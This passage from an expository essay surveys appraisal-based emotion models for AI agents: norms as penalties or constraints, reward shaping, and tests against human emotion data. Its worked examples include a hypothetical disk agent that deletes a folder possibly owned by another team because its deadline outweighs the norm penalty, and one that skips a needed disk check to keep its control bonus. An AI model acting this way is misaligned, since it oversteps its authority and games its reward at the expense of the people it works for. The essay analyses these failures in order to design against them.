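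If the agent treats the norm as a penalty, deletion is worth 10 − 0.6 − 0.3 × 15 = 4.9, so the agent goes ahead. In the first example, deletion was worth −5.6 because the policy covered any folder that *might* belong to another team. Here the agent discounts the penalty because it may not be breaking the rule. A penalty above 31.3 would stop it, but if the deadline were worth 20, the penalty would have to exceed 64.7. A sufficiently important goal can outweigh any penalty the designer sets.

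A constraint removes this trade-off. Arkin and colleagues' drone has an "ethical governor" that checks every proposed strike against prohibitions based on the laws of war. In one simulation, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral and its controller orders an attack. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a protected cultural site, and tells the human commander why.

However, a constraint needs a rule for missing evidence. If the prohibition applies only when the agent has proof that another team owns the folder, a 0.3 chance that one does isn't enough, and the agent deletes the folder. If the agent instead needs proof that it has permission, it leaves the folder alone and may miss the deadline. The governor is similarly cautious and forbids firing until the drone has identified its target with enough certainty. Arkin and colleagues suggest that the drone could meanwhile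 maneuver to get better evidence.

The disk agent can do the equivalent by asking the owner. If the answer is reliable, the agent can delete the folder in the 70 percent of cases where no other team needs it, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, minus any loss from the delay.

| How the designer encodes the norm | What the agent does | Expected value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost of 15 | Deletes the folder | 4.9 | An important goal can outweigh the norm |
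| A constraint that needs proof of a violation | Deletes the folder | 9.4 | Missing evidence counts as permission |
| A constraint that needs proof of permission | Leaves the folder | 0 | It blocks many harmless deletions |
| An appraisal that triggers a question | Asks first | 7 minus the cost of delay | Someone has to answer in time |
| An appraisal that triggers repair | Deletes the folder and restores it if the owner objects | 9.4 with a backup, −2 without | It can't undo permanent damage |

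Only the first row assigns a penalty to breaking the rule itself. An agent that weighs the norm this way can ask for permission, if it thinks of asking, and it will do so if the penalty for delay is less than 2.1. If that penalty is 3, it would delete the folder without permission. An agent that needs proof of permission would still ask, because its only alternative is to leave the folder alone. The best arrangement for this case is therefore a constraint that requires permission, along with an appraisal that prompts the agent to seek it. If nobody answers by six o'clock, the agent should leave the folder alone or compress its logs.

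Repair is useful when something goes wrong anyway, but guilt after the act comes too late to save files that have no backup. Gratch and Marsella mention "anticipatory guilt", which seems to help enforce norms such as fairness. An agent could predict its guilt before acting, but if it gives that guilt a number and weighs it against the deadline, it treats the guilt as just another disadvantage to trade off.

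### Norms that conflict or that nobody wrote down

Designers have developed this check less than the others. Zhang and colleagues left norms out of their reinforcement learning model because norms bring in other agents. The review *Computational Emotion Models* covers two decades of programs, mostly based on appraisal theory. None had all the features the review identifies as important, one of which is attention to ethics. Some researchers have tried to add ethics, such as Ojha, Vitale and Williams, who in 2017 proposed a layer of ethical reasoning above appraisal.

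Norms can conflict. A privacy policy may require the disk agent to delete old customer logs, while an audit policy forbids it. Arkin and colleagues' governor checks prohibitions before obligations, so an agent built the same way would keep the logs. This order gives a definite answer, but they chose it for weapons, where doing nothing is usually safer, and keeping personal data too long can be harmful.

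It can also be difficult for an agent to know what the norms are. The laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid, but Arkin and colleagues expect that areas such as healthcare would need deeper reasoning. An office may have no written rule about a shared folder, only a habit of asking whoever edited it last. An agent would have to infer this habit from how people behave. Language models can often state such norms but sometimes go on to break them.

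### Distance from the limit of authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a more specific standard for the agent, based on what its user has authorized it to do. The paper describes a design for assistants that act on someone's behalf without waiting for instructions. The design keeps a variable for social and emotional sensitivity, similar to Scherer's norm check, and adds "permission proximity", which measures how close an action comes to the limit of the agent's authority.

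The agent considers acting on a commitment only when that commitment's level of readiness exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when an action would be close to the limit of the agent's authority, risky, uncertain, socially sensitive or disruptive to the user. It falls when the situation is urgent or when doing nothing could cause harm. Once a commitment passes the threshold, the agent compares the actions it has permission to take, including asking, waiting and doing nothing.

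Firm limits apply separately from the threshold. The agent can't choose a forbidden action however valuable it seems, give another agent more authority than it has itself, or change its own limits through learning. The design combines these limits with graded caution and the option to ask.

Ferreira presents the design as theory and reports no experiments. The design also doesn't specify how to calculate the distance to a limit, which is difficult in the disk case because the agent doesn't know which side of the limit the folder is on. There is a separate variable for uncertainty, but the check for forbidden actions relies on what the agent believes. If the agent wrongly believes that it owns the folder, the check will allow the deletion.

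The threshold could also prevent useful questions. Suppose the disk agent notices on its own that space is running out, and its readiness to act is 0.6. Because the only large folder may belong to another team, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The agent then neither deletes the folder nor asks about it, because it considers asking only after its readiness passes the threshold. If a user orders the cleanup, this problem doesn't arise, because direct instructions bypass the threshold. For an agent that acts on its own initiative, a designer could set a lower threshold for asking than for deleting.

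## How appraisals change what an agent learns and does

An appraisal changes nothing unless another part of the program uses it. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers and found several agents whose emotions had no effect on what they learned or did. Their designers wanted to test a psychological theory or show people what a robot was doing. In the other agents, emotions or appraisals act through one or more of these routes:

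| Route | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Appraisals of the latest step | A bonus or penalty on top of the task's own reward |
| State | The agent's current emotion | Separate learned values for each emotion |
| Learning settings | How well things are going | A new learning rate, discount factor or level of exploration |
| Attention and effort | Quick appraisals of what the agent has noticed | What to examine next, or how far ahead to plan |
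| Action | The current feeling and its intensity | A choice, such as giving up on a goal |

The social robot Maggie, for example, uses the second route. When something frightens it, fear becomes part of its state, so it learns action values that apply only when it is afraid.

A bonus changes the values an agent learns, so its influence can last after the appraisal ends, as it did in most of Prasad's anxious grid agents. A change in attention usually ends when the appraisal does, so a faulty appraisal is easier to correct than it would be with a bonus.

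### Rewards made from appraisals

Designers who use the reward route usually add the appraisals to the reward for the task, each with its own weight:

r = r_task + w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ

Moerland and colleagues give two examples of appraisals that fit this formula. Goal relevance can be 1/(1 + d), where *d* is the agent's estimate of its distance from the goal. It rises from 0.25 at three steps away to 0.5 at one step. Recency can be 1 − 1/c, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last visited a state. A state last visited 20 steps ago scores 0.95, and one visited one step ago scores zero. Such bonuses give the agent feedback on every step, which helps when the task itself gives a reward only at the end.

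Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014), in *Learning by Appraising*, argue that rewards of this kind can help agents overcome the limits of their perception. Moerland and colleagues describe the four appraisals in this line of work. Relevance measures closeness to the goal, and valence compares the current reward with the learned value. Novelty falls and control rises with the number of times the agent has visited a state, so the two could largely cancel out if they have similar weights.

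The experimenters find the weights by search. They train an agent with one set of weights and measure how well it does at the task itself, not counting the bonuses. They repeat this with other weights and keep the best set. A bonus that distracts the agent from its task lowers this score, so the search tends to eliminate it, at least in the environments tested.

In later work, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched for the appraisals as well as the weights. They used genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas by keeping the best, changing them at random and recombining them. The formulas were reward functions built from information such as visit counts, action values and the distance to an estimated goal. Each agent learned to hunt prey in small grid worlds that it could only partly perceive,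 and its score was the number of prey it caught. Five signals emerged from the most successful agents:

- **Fitness** estimates the task reward for an action.
- **Value** estimates the long-term reward for an action.
- **Advantage** compares an action with the best one available.
- **Predictability** is the probability that an action leads to a particular state.
- **Novelty** measures how unfamiliar a state is, with a negative sign.

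Sequeira and colleagues then tried the five signals in larger worlds based on the game Pac-Man. They sampled weights at random and found that combinations of the signals guided learning better than the task reward alone.

This is good evidence that the signals are useful beyond the worlds in which they emerged. It is weaker evidence that they are specifically emotional, because fitness, value and advantage are standard quantities in reinforcement learning, and the search could only combine ingredients that the experimenters supplied. None of the five signals measures blame or compliance with a norm. The agents with added signals also benefited from a search over weights, so a fair comparison would give another type of bonus a search of the same size.

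In *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2008) describes a new component of Soar, the architecture that EMA runs on. This component, the appraisal detector, implements Scherer's theory. It combines individual appraisals into an emotion, adds the effect of mood to get a feeling, and calculates the feeling's intensity. Soar uses this intensity as a reward to adjust the numbers that determine which action it prefers. Laird reports that this significantly speeds up learning.

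However, the comparison behind this result favors the emotional agent. Moerland and colleagues point out that Marinier and Laird's Soar agent and the agent by Sequeira and colleagues both used an estimate of the distance to the goal, which the ordinary agents didn't have. An agent that knows roughly how far it is from the exit should learn a maze faster, whether or not this information is labeled an appraisal. A better comparison would give both agents the estimate and let only one turn it into a feeling.

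### Changing how fast an agent learns and explores

A learning agent has to choose between the action that looks best and others that might turn out better. One common method gives each action a probability that depends on its learned value:

P(a) = exp(β q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β q(s, b))

The sum covers every available action *b*. The agent explores widely when β is small and nearly always takes the action it values most when β is large. If the disk agent values compressing its logs at 1 and clearing a cache at 0.5, it compresses the logs 62 percent of the time when β is 1 and 99 percent of the time when β is 10.

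In one of Broekens's earlier models, the agent judges how well it is doing by comparing its recent average reward with its long-term average, and uses the result to set β. In another, the same comparison influences how far ahead the agent simulates before it acts. Both models use a signal that any learning agent can compute, and neither changes the task's reward.

It is less clear which emotion should control which setting. Moerland and colleagues describe a system by Shi and colleagues in which fear affects the learning rate, and another by von Haugwitz and colleagues that sets the discount factor to 1 − fear and the learning rate to 1 − surprise. In the second system, a fear of 0.9 lowers the discount factor to 0.1, so a penalty two steps away counts for only 1 percent of its size. A disk agent with that much fear would almost ignore tomorrow morning's complaint. At a surprise of 0.9, the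 agent would also learn very little from the event that surprised it. That could be sensible if the event was a fluke, but not if someone had changed the server.

Learning the connections between appraisals and behavior avoids some of the guesswork. In 2015 work praised by Moerland and colleagues, Williams and colleagues trained a robot's navigation system to adjust its own settings in response to signals such as progress, control, pain and novelty. One learned pattern sped the robot up in response to progress and control, and another slowed it down in response to pain and novelty. The researchers named these patterns "happy" and "fear" only after they had emerged. Marinier's thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, also extends the Soar model to set its learning and exploration rates automatically.

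### Directing attention and giving up

Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2008) used Soar to test two other effects of appraisals, on attention and on the decision to abandon a goal. Their agent moves through a maze toward a known location. Before it examines anything closely, it quickly appraises suddenness, pleasantness and relevance to its goal, and these appraisals affect what it attends to next.

If the agent can't make direct progress, it sets itself a subtask, such as moving away from the goal to get around a wall. During a subtask, it may give up if its feeling of conduciveness is negative. It chooses between giving up and examining the remaining directions, and the chance of giving up rises exponentially with the intensity of the negative feeling. That chance also rises as the agent rules out directions, because fewer alternatives remain. Mood moves 10 percent of the way toward the current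 emotion at each step, so a single setback during a good run is less likely to make the agent quit.

They ran 1,000 trials in each of five mazes. In the first four, the goal was 44 moves from the start.

| Maze | Can the agent reach the goal? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open path | Yes | The agent always finished |
| Same path lined with walls | Yes | It always finished, but took longer |
| One detour | Yes | It sometimes gave up |
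| Four detours | Yes | It sometimes gave up |
| Blocked | No | It gave up slightly sooner than in the maze with four detours |

The second maze shows a drawback of letting appraisals guide attention. Its walls left the agent with fewer possible moves but gave it more interesting things to look at, and it spent time looking at them. In an office, a similar agent might examine a sudden burst of harmless log messages and miss an old folder that has no backup.

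Stopping in the blocked maze saved effort that the agent could have spent on another goal. But in the mazes with detours, the same rule made it abandon a goal it could have reached. Marinier and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could give up without any emotions, and they had no existing system to compare theirs with. An obvious baseline would be an agent that stops after a fixed number of steps without getting closer. The appraisal rule would be worthwhile if an agent using it abandoned fewer solvable mazes than the baseline agent while spending the same amount of time in the blocked maze.

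More recent designs have the same gap in their evidence. The survey *Artificial Emotion* (2025) describes NEMO, a system for robots that work with people in healthcare and education, which reorders its subtasks according to its emotional state. The survey also reports that an emotion-driven path planner by Sidler and colleagues produced significantly different speeds and completion times from a planner without emotion. These differences show that emotion affects the planner's behavior, but not that it improves it, since a faster robot may also have more collisions.

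*Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) proposes a controller in which feelings directly bias the choice of action. In its example, an agent in a crowd has one channel for a state like loneliness and another for a state like feeling crowded. Each channel has its own valence and intensity, so the agent can track two conflicting pressures that a single score would merge.

### The redundancy objection

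An agent that already has the correct value of every action in every state can choose the action with the highest value. Any appraisal it computes from those values only rearranges numbers it already has, so the appraisal can't improve its choice. For example, if the agent values restoring a backup above reporting the loss, it should restore the backup, and appraising its power wouldn't change that decision.

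Broekens's own theory is compatible with this objection, since he writes that fear doesn't drive behavior. In the ravine example, his wife holds their son firmly because she anticipates a loss of value, and the fear is an expression of that adjustment.

The objection is sound, but few agents meet its conditions. A folder described by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has a backup or whether anyone opened it this week, could be in more than a million states, and no agent will try deleting a folder in each of them. The agent also has to act before it has learned the correct values, and it may not be able to see everything that matters. A compact signal could help with any of these problems.

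The experiments by Sequeira and colleagues give the best support for this reply, particularly where perception is limited. For example, if the disk agent looks after several servers but can see only the one it is working on, a server with plenty of free space looks the same whether the agent last checked it a minute ago or a week ago. A bonus for visiting servers it hasn't checked recently would send the agent back to them. This appraisal comes from the agent's history rather than its values, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly.

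It is still unclear whether the agent should receive this information as a reward. The engineer could instead add "days since last check" to the agent's observations and let the agent learn how to use it. Comparing the two designs would separate the benefit of remembering from the benefit of having something like a feeling about what is remembered.

Other experiments provide weaker evidence. The Soar maze experiments show that an agent can use feelings to limit wasted effort, but not that it does so better than a simple cutoff. The faster learning in Soar may come from the distance estimate. Moerland and colleagues also found no case of researchers reproducing a test scenario from someone else's work on emotion, and most of the agents had few states to learn about. The evidence therefore comes mainly from small worlds that designers built for their own agents.

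### Curiosity bonuses as rivals

Many researchers, without drawing on any theory of emotion, give agents an extra reward for exploring. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common methods. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a network to predict what the agent will observe after an action, and adds a reward proportional to the squared prediction error. Random Network Distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the arbitrary outputs of another, fixed network. The copy is poor in unfamiliar states, so the squared difference between the two outputs serves as a measure of novelty.

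ICM and RND are close to the appraisals of novelty and predictability. They also work with complex observations such as images, where visit counts are little use because an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. An appraisal-based reward should therefore have to outperform them. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists earlier studies that compared ICM, RND, visit counts and other bonuses with one another. The appraisal experiments described above instead compared agents with and without appraisals.

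The best bonus seems to depend on the task. In *ARM-FM* (2025), ICM consistently did better than RND and a third bonus, Disagreement, on DoorKey, a set of grid tasks in which the agent must find a key to get through a locked door. But *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) found little difference in the final performance of a language-model agent that had to mix paints in a simulated science laboratory. The agent normally received an exploration bonus specific to its design. Replacing this bonus with RND, halving it or doubling it mainly affected how quickly and steadily the agent learned. Without any bonus, the agent stopped improving at a lower level.

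This is a single task, and none of its bonuses used appraisals of control or norms. Still, the result suggests that beating an agent with no bonus is not enough to credit appraisal theory for an appraisal bonus's success, because almost any reasonable incentive to explore might have produced the same gain.

Appraisals could help more than a pure novelty bonus where exploration is dangerous. A novelty bonus alone would reward the disk agent for trying an unfamiliar delete command on an unfamiliar folder. An agent that also appraised its coping potential could explore freely where it had a working backup and carefully where it didn't. To test this, researchers could give one agent RND alone and another RND plus a measure of reversibility, then compare how much each learned and how many files it destroyed. A third agent with a plain penalty for irreversible actions would show whether the appraisal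 did more than an ordinary safety rule.

### When a bonus changes the best policy

An added reward can speed up learning, but it can also change which behavior earns the most reward, so that even an agent that learns perfectly does the wrong thing.

The relevance bonus is an example. Suppose the goal is worth 2, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is one step away. If it enters the goal, it receives 2 plus a relevance bonus of 1, for a total of 3, and the episode ends. If it stays where it is, it receives a bonus of 0.5 on every step, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Staying is worth more than entering, so with the bonus the best policy is to stand beside the goal forever.

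*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends exploration bonuses that fade to zero as the agent learns its environment. The bonuses should also distinguish what the agent doesn't yet know from what is random. Otherwise, an agent could keep collecting rewards for watching something it can never predict. A novelty bonus based on visit counts can fade this way, but a recency bonus doesn't, because any place the agent leaves alone eventually counts as neglected again. That is the purpose of the bonus for the servers, but in a maze it could keep pulling the agent away from the exit.

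There is also a way to add a lasting bonus without changing the best policy. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this works if the bonus has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. In tasks that end, Φ must be zero in every final state. This is potential-based shaping. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, each payment cancels the one before it, until only −Φ of the starting state remains. The total bonus is therefore the same whatever the agent does, and it can't make a worse policy look better.

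Using relevance as the potential solves the problem of the agent beside the goal. Staying now gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 on every step, for a discounted total of −0.5. Entering the goal gives 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Entering therefore returns 2 more than staying, the same difference as with no bonus.

Most appraisal rewards don't meet this condition. Moerland and colleagues note that these rewards usually add the appraisal itself at each step rather than its change from the previous step. An agent can then keep collecting the bonus by staying wherever its appraisals are good.

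Rewarding an agent for its appraised control can make it avoid work that it needs to do. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that some existing bonuses already push agents toward states they can control. For example, suppose the disk agent has a ten-hour shift and should run a disk check worth 3. The check takes four hours, and the agent can't intervene while it runs. The agent's control is 0.9 during normal work and 0.1 during the check, and it receives its control score as a bonus every hour. For simplicity, later hours count as much as earlier ones.

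| | Reward for the check | Total control bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the check | 0 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 9 |
| Run the check | 3 | 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.8 | 8.8 |

The agent skips the check every day because its reward includes points for being in control, whatever that control achieves, and checking would lose it 3.2 of those points. It judges both the disk and its own control correctly.

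Reducing the weight only partly solves the problem. At half the weight, the check lowers the agent's control bonus by 1.6 points, so the agent runs the check but would still skip an equally long job worth 1 point. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) notes a related limitation, which is that a framework for balancing users' short-term engagement against their long-term well-being uses the same weights in every situation. If control is used as a potential instead, the total bonus is −0.9 with or without the check, so the agent runs it.

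Potential-based shaping can't give an agent a concern that its task reward lacks. If the task rewards only free disk space, a potential based on respect for other teams' files may change how quickly the agent learns, but the best policy will still be to delete them. To protect those files, a designer has to change the task reward or forbid the deletion.

Low control is mostly useful as a reason to prepare. The disk agent could back up important files and warn the server's users before going ahead with the check. The Soar agent can consider giving up only when its feeling of conduciveness is negative, so low control alone isn't enough to make it quit. Marinier and colleagues compare some of its moves to washing the dishes, which is unpleasant but necessary to make progress.

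## Tests against human emotions and judgments

Most of these models come from theories of human emotion, so an obvious way to test them is to compare them with people. How useful this test is depends on the model's purpose. A model of human psychology has to match people, but Marsella and colleagues write that for a virtual character, closeness to human behavior may matter less or even be undesirable.

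Developers have often settled for measuring believability, by showing people a character's behavior and asking how believable it seems. Gratch and Marsella object that nobody agrees on what "believability" means. In a health application that one of them developed, people found the cartoon animation highly believable even though its designers had deliberately made it unrealistic.

More precise tests compare a model's emotion labels, appraisals, changes over time or choices with those of people. Labels are the easiest to collect, and the stories about the online exam relied on them, but a model can get a label right for the wrong reason. Comparing appraisals catches some of these errors, because the model must also judge control or likelihood as people do. Following an episode over time is a harder test, because the model has to respond to new information. Choices are closest to what an agent's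 designer cares about, although two people can make the same choice for different reasons.

### EMA and a stress questionnaire

Gratch and Marsella's test of EMA, published in 2004 with a journal version in 2005, compares both appraisals and changes over time. They used the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, which clinicians use to see how closely someone's reactions resemble those of healthy adults. In one episode, a person can't find a document they urgently need to prove their qualifications. It is still missing a few days later, and in the end they have to show their credentials in a less satisfactory way. At each phase, respondents report what they would feel, how they would judge the situation and what they would do.

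Each episode is either a threatened loss, in which something bad may be about to happen, or a setback, in which something bad has already happened but the person may be able to reverse it. Each kind can end well or badly, which makes four scenarios.

Gratch and Marsella rewrote each questionnaire scenario as a plan for EMA and changed the probabilities from phase to phase. In the setback scenario, a friend has moved away and joining a club might restore the lost companionship. The chance that this works is 66 percent at first, then 33 percent, and finally 100 or zero. In the threatened-loss scenario, the chance of losing something valuable rises from 50 to 75 percent before the outcome becomes certain. EMA generated coping strategies at each phase, but these didn't affect the next phase.

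| Trend among healthy adults | EMA's result |
|---|---|
| Setbacks seem more controllable and changeable than threatened losses | Matched |
| Control and changeability fall over time | Partly: control over a threatened loss was always zero |
| Negative feelings grow, and depend strongly on the ending | Matched |
| Setbacks cause more anger and less sadness | Partly: more anger, but also more sadness |
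| Less control leads to less action on the problem | Matched |
| Less control may lead to more passivity | Matched |
| Less ambiguity leads to less searching for information | Matched |
| Less ambiguity leads to more suppression of information | Matched |
| Less control leads to more coping through beliefs and desires | Matched |

Seven full matches out of nine is a good result, but some of them were close to guaranteed. Control falls during a setback because Gratch and Marsella lowered the chance that joining the club would work. EMA's rules make it act when control is high and change its beliefs or desires when control is low, so the trends for coping mostly confirm that the rules agree with the psychology behind them. EMA has no variable for ambiguity, so Gratch and Marsella used changeability instead.

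The test still has advantages over one that the modelers invent themselves, because other researchers wrote the episodes and the comparison covers a sequence of reactions. Gratch and Marsella acknowledge that they had some freedom in turning the episodes into plans, and that an average across many people may not describe any one person well. They suggest a stricter test using each person's own expectations and preferences.

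The two partial failures have different causes. EMA calculated no control over a threatened loss because the plan contained no action the agent could take against it. Adding such an action would solve the problem without changing the theory. The extra sadness came from the theory EMA followed, the OCC model, in which distress begins as soon as something undesirable has happened. A setback therefore produced distress immediately, while a threatened loss produced only fear until it became certain. Many other theories also link sadness to a lack of control.

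A bad theory can be hard to tell from a bad program. In *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal*, Broekens and DeGroot point out that a program's unexpected emotion may come from a bug, the theory, or an unknown influence on the people in the comparison. Developers may then adjust the program until its behavior looks right. Broekens and DeGroot recommend first writing the theory in a formal notation, so that developers can check the program against the theory and, separately, the theory against people.

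In the 2009 version of EMA, an agent gets angry only if it has at least some control over the harm, a change Marsella and Gratch credit to their evaluation studies. This rule fits the questionnaire, in which people are angrier about setbacks they might reverse. But it doesn't remove the extra sadness. The 2009 version still labels every certain, undesirable state as sadness, so the friend's departure would make the agent both angry and sad. To match the trend in the questionnaire, the sadness rule would also need a condition about control.

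### Rival rules in a game of Battleship

Programs that use the same appraisals can still calculate different strengths for the same emotion. *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* (Gratch, Marsella and colleagues, 2009) sorted the rules existing programs use for this into a few types and compared them with the feelings of people playing Battleship, a board game in which two players try to sink each other's hidden ships.

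The players believed that they could win or lose up to $10. Their opponent, a member of the research team, watched their board through a hidden camera and controlled the hits and misses so that half of the players won and half lost. At the start, near the end and after the game, the players rated five emotions from 0 to 100, along with how much they wanted to win and how likely they thought they were to win. The analysis covers 101 players and four of the emotions.

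The table gives R² for each type of rule. "Probability" means the probability of winning for joy and hope, and of losing for sadness and fear.

| How the rule computes intensity | Joy | Sadness | Hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility × probability | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Utility + probability | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Utility × change in probability | Worse than the average | Worse than the average | Worse than the average | Worse than the average |
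| Utility × probability, past a threshold | Worse than the average | Worse than the average | Worse than the average | Worse than the average |

A model that did "worse than the average" was less accurate than predicting the same average rating every time. For hope and fear, the results support EMA's multiplication over FLAME's addition, and FLAME's specific formulas also did badly.

EMA's rule for joy and sadness has weaker support. It uses a threshold, so a player should feel joy only when victory is certain. The only significant changes in joy and sadness followed this pattern, but the rule fitted the ratings poorly overall. Gratch and colleagues suggest that players also felt joy each time they sank a ship, which would make a threshold rule look like multiplication. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask players about individual ships.

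The high R² values also need some caution. Gratch and colleagues divided the players into four groups by how much they wanted to win, then fitted the rules to each group's average ratings. Averaging removes differences between people, so the same formula could predict one player's fear much less accurately. The researchers also let the fitting procedure adjust each rule's scale and exponents, so the results support the general form of a rule more than any program's exact numbers.

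The poor result for changes in probability is relevant to theories that treat emotion as a TD error. Rules based on such changes have done well in experiments with gambles, where one event reveals the outcome. In Battleship, the odds shift gradually, so the size of the change depends on the point from which it is measured. Winning players put their chances at about 55 percent at the start and 76 percent near the end, a rise of 21 points, but the change since the last move may be almost nothing. A TD error has the same difficulty, because a designer has to decide how long one step is.

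The game also tested EMA's coping strategies. Players who were losing came to care less about winning, as EMA's distancing strategy predicts, and there was weaker evidence that they tried less hard. Losing players who had most wanted to win were, if anything, more pessimistic about their chances, although EMA predicts wishful thinking in this group. Among winning players, the more they had wanted to win, the higher they rated their chances (a correlation of 0.46). EMA doesn't explain this result because it applies wishful thinking only to negative emotions.

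Appraisal models also predict that the surface details of a situation shouldn't affect emotions. If two games give a player the same stakes, odds and control, they should produce the same emotions even if one involves ships and the other coins. *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* (2015) tests this idea with people playing two very different competitive games. An engineer could test the disk agent similarly, by changing a folder's name and contents while keeping its owner, backup and importance the same, and checking that the agent assigns the same value to deleting it.

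### Emotions that observers attribute

The Battleship players rated their own feelings, but in other tests people predict what someone else will feel. Saxe and Houlihan (2017) argue in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind* that a facial expression alone gives observers little reliable information. To tell guilt from disappointment, observers work out how the other person sees the event in light of her goals, beliefs and moral values.

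*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models these inferences using the British game show *Golden Balls*. In the version used in the research, as MIT describes it, two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a $100,000 pot. If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets everything. If both steal, neither gets anything.

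The model works in three steps:

1. It infers a player's likely motives and expectations from the choice to split or steal. The motives include money, fairness and reputation.
2. It compares the outcome with these motives and expectations to compute appraisals. Houlihan (2022) describes these as utilities, prediction errors and counterfactuals, which are comparisons with what would have happened otherwise.
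3. It uses a learned mapping to turn the appraisals into predicted intensities for 20 emotions, including joy, relief, guilt and envy.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first step works. Suppose half of all players are greedy and steal 80 percent of the time, while the other half want a fair result and steal only 20 percent of the time, out of fear that their partner will. If a player steals, the chance that she is greedy rises from 50 to 80 percent:

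0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If her partner steals too, both leave with nothing. A greedy player is mainly disappointed about the money. A player who stole only to protect herself may be relieved that her partner didn't take the whole pot, but embarrassed that the audience saw her steal. A player who splits while the partner steals also gets nothing, but observers would expect her to feel envy or anger and no guilt. A model based only on money would predict the same emotions in all of these cases, because the payoff is the same.

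Houlihan and colleagues tested this point by comparing their full model with one that used only monetary motives. The money-only model couldn't account for the observers' predictions, and social motives contributed to the predictions for nearly every emotion. Monetary motives may be enough in simpler situations. An earlier model by Desmond Ong and colleagues used only rewards and prediction errors, and explained 75 percent of the variance in what observers expected lottery players to feel. But lottery players make no choices and can't betray anyone, so observers have little reason to expect guilt or envy.

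The results show that appraisals can describe how people reason about emotion, but they don't show what the contestants felt. If observers expect every thief to feel guilty and most thieves feel only pleased, the model will match the observers and repeat their mistake. The exam stories have this limitation too, since readers rated the feelings of fictional students. In the stress questionnaire, people imagine their own reactions, which may differ from how they would react in practice. Battleship comes closest to measuring felt emotion, although players' ratings may partly reflect what they think they ought to feel.

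A model of attributed emotion could help the disk agent predict how people will respond. If the agent expects a folder's owner to be angry about a deletion, it has a reason to ask first. But predicted anger is a poor measure of a file's value, because the owner might not notice the loss of an important file or might be furious about losing a worthless one.

### Do appraisals cause emotions?

Appraisals and emotions go together in people's reports. Ellsworth and Smith (1988), in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, asked people to recall unpleasant experiences that involved particular appraisals, such as someone else being responsible or nobody having control. The amount of anger, sadness and guilt people reported differed reliably with the appraisal, in line with the theory. But people may remember an event in a way that fits the emotion they associate with it. Someone who remembers being furious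 may conclude that another person was to blame.

Researchers have long disagreed about how appraisal relates to emotion. Marsella and Gratch distinguish views in which appraisal causes an emotion, forms part of it, or is an explanation that people come up with after noticing a bodily reaction. In EMA, appraisal causes emotion, although mood can also influence later appraisals.

Constructionists, such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, think people start with a general sense of feeling good or bad, calm or agitated, and use learned concepts to make sense of it. They reject the idea that an event sets off a ready-made emotion like anger. Blaming someone could then help make the experience anger without having started it.

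Appraisal theorists can accept much of this. Scherer defines an emotion as coordinated changes in the body and mind in response to evaluating an event. This definition doesn't require a ready-made package of changes for each emotion word. In Scherer and Moors's *The Emotion Process* (2018), appraisal comes first, followed by action tendencies and bodily responses, then conscious feeling, and finally the label. People could therefore construct the label even if an appraisal caused the earlier changes. Lazarus's film experiments support this reply, because the introductions changed viewers' heart rates as well as how they described their feelings. But the experiments don't rule out that some reported appraisals are explanations after the fact.

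Agnes Moors has developed a goal-directed theory that questions the role of emotion in causing behavior. According to this theory, someone who notices a gap between a situation and a goal looks for the action with the best expected result. Someone cheated out of money might shout at the cheat because shouting seems likely to get the money back. This explanation doesn't require a separate step in which blame produces anger and anger produces an urge to attack.

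An appraisal theorist can reply that noticing the gap between situation and goal is a judgment of conduciveness, and that estimating whether shouting will work is a judgment of coping potential. Moors's goal-directed theory would then keep appraisals and drop the link from each emotion to a type of action. The two views lead to different predictions when attacking is clearly useless. If anger has its own link to attack, someone who was cheated should still feel an urge to shout at the cheat after the cheat has left the country. If the goal-directed theory is right, the urge should disappear unless shouting serves another goal, such as getting sympathy.

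In the Battleship experiment, Gratch and colleagues controlled the hits and misses, so they know that the course of the game changed both the players' estimates and their emotions. But the players rated both at the same moments, so the experiment can't show whether the estimates influenced the emotions or the reverse.

The developer of a program decides what causes what, so developers can build an agent whose appraisals control its actions without settling the dispute. The dispute matters more when they use human reports as training data. If anger partly determines whom people blame, an agent that learns from their reports could learn to treat anger as evidence of guilt. A furious user's complaint would then make the agent more certain that another team had deleted a file, even if the logs recorded a disk failure.

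### Matching people and valuing situations well

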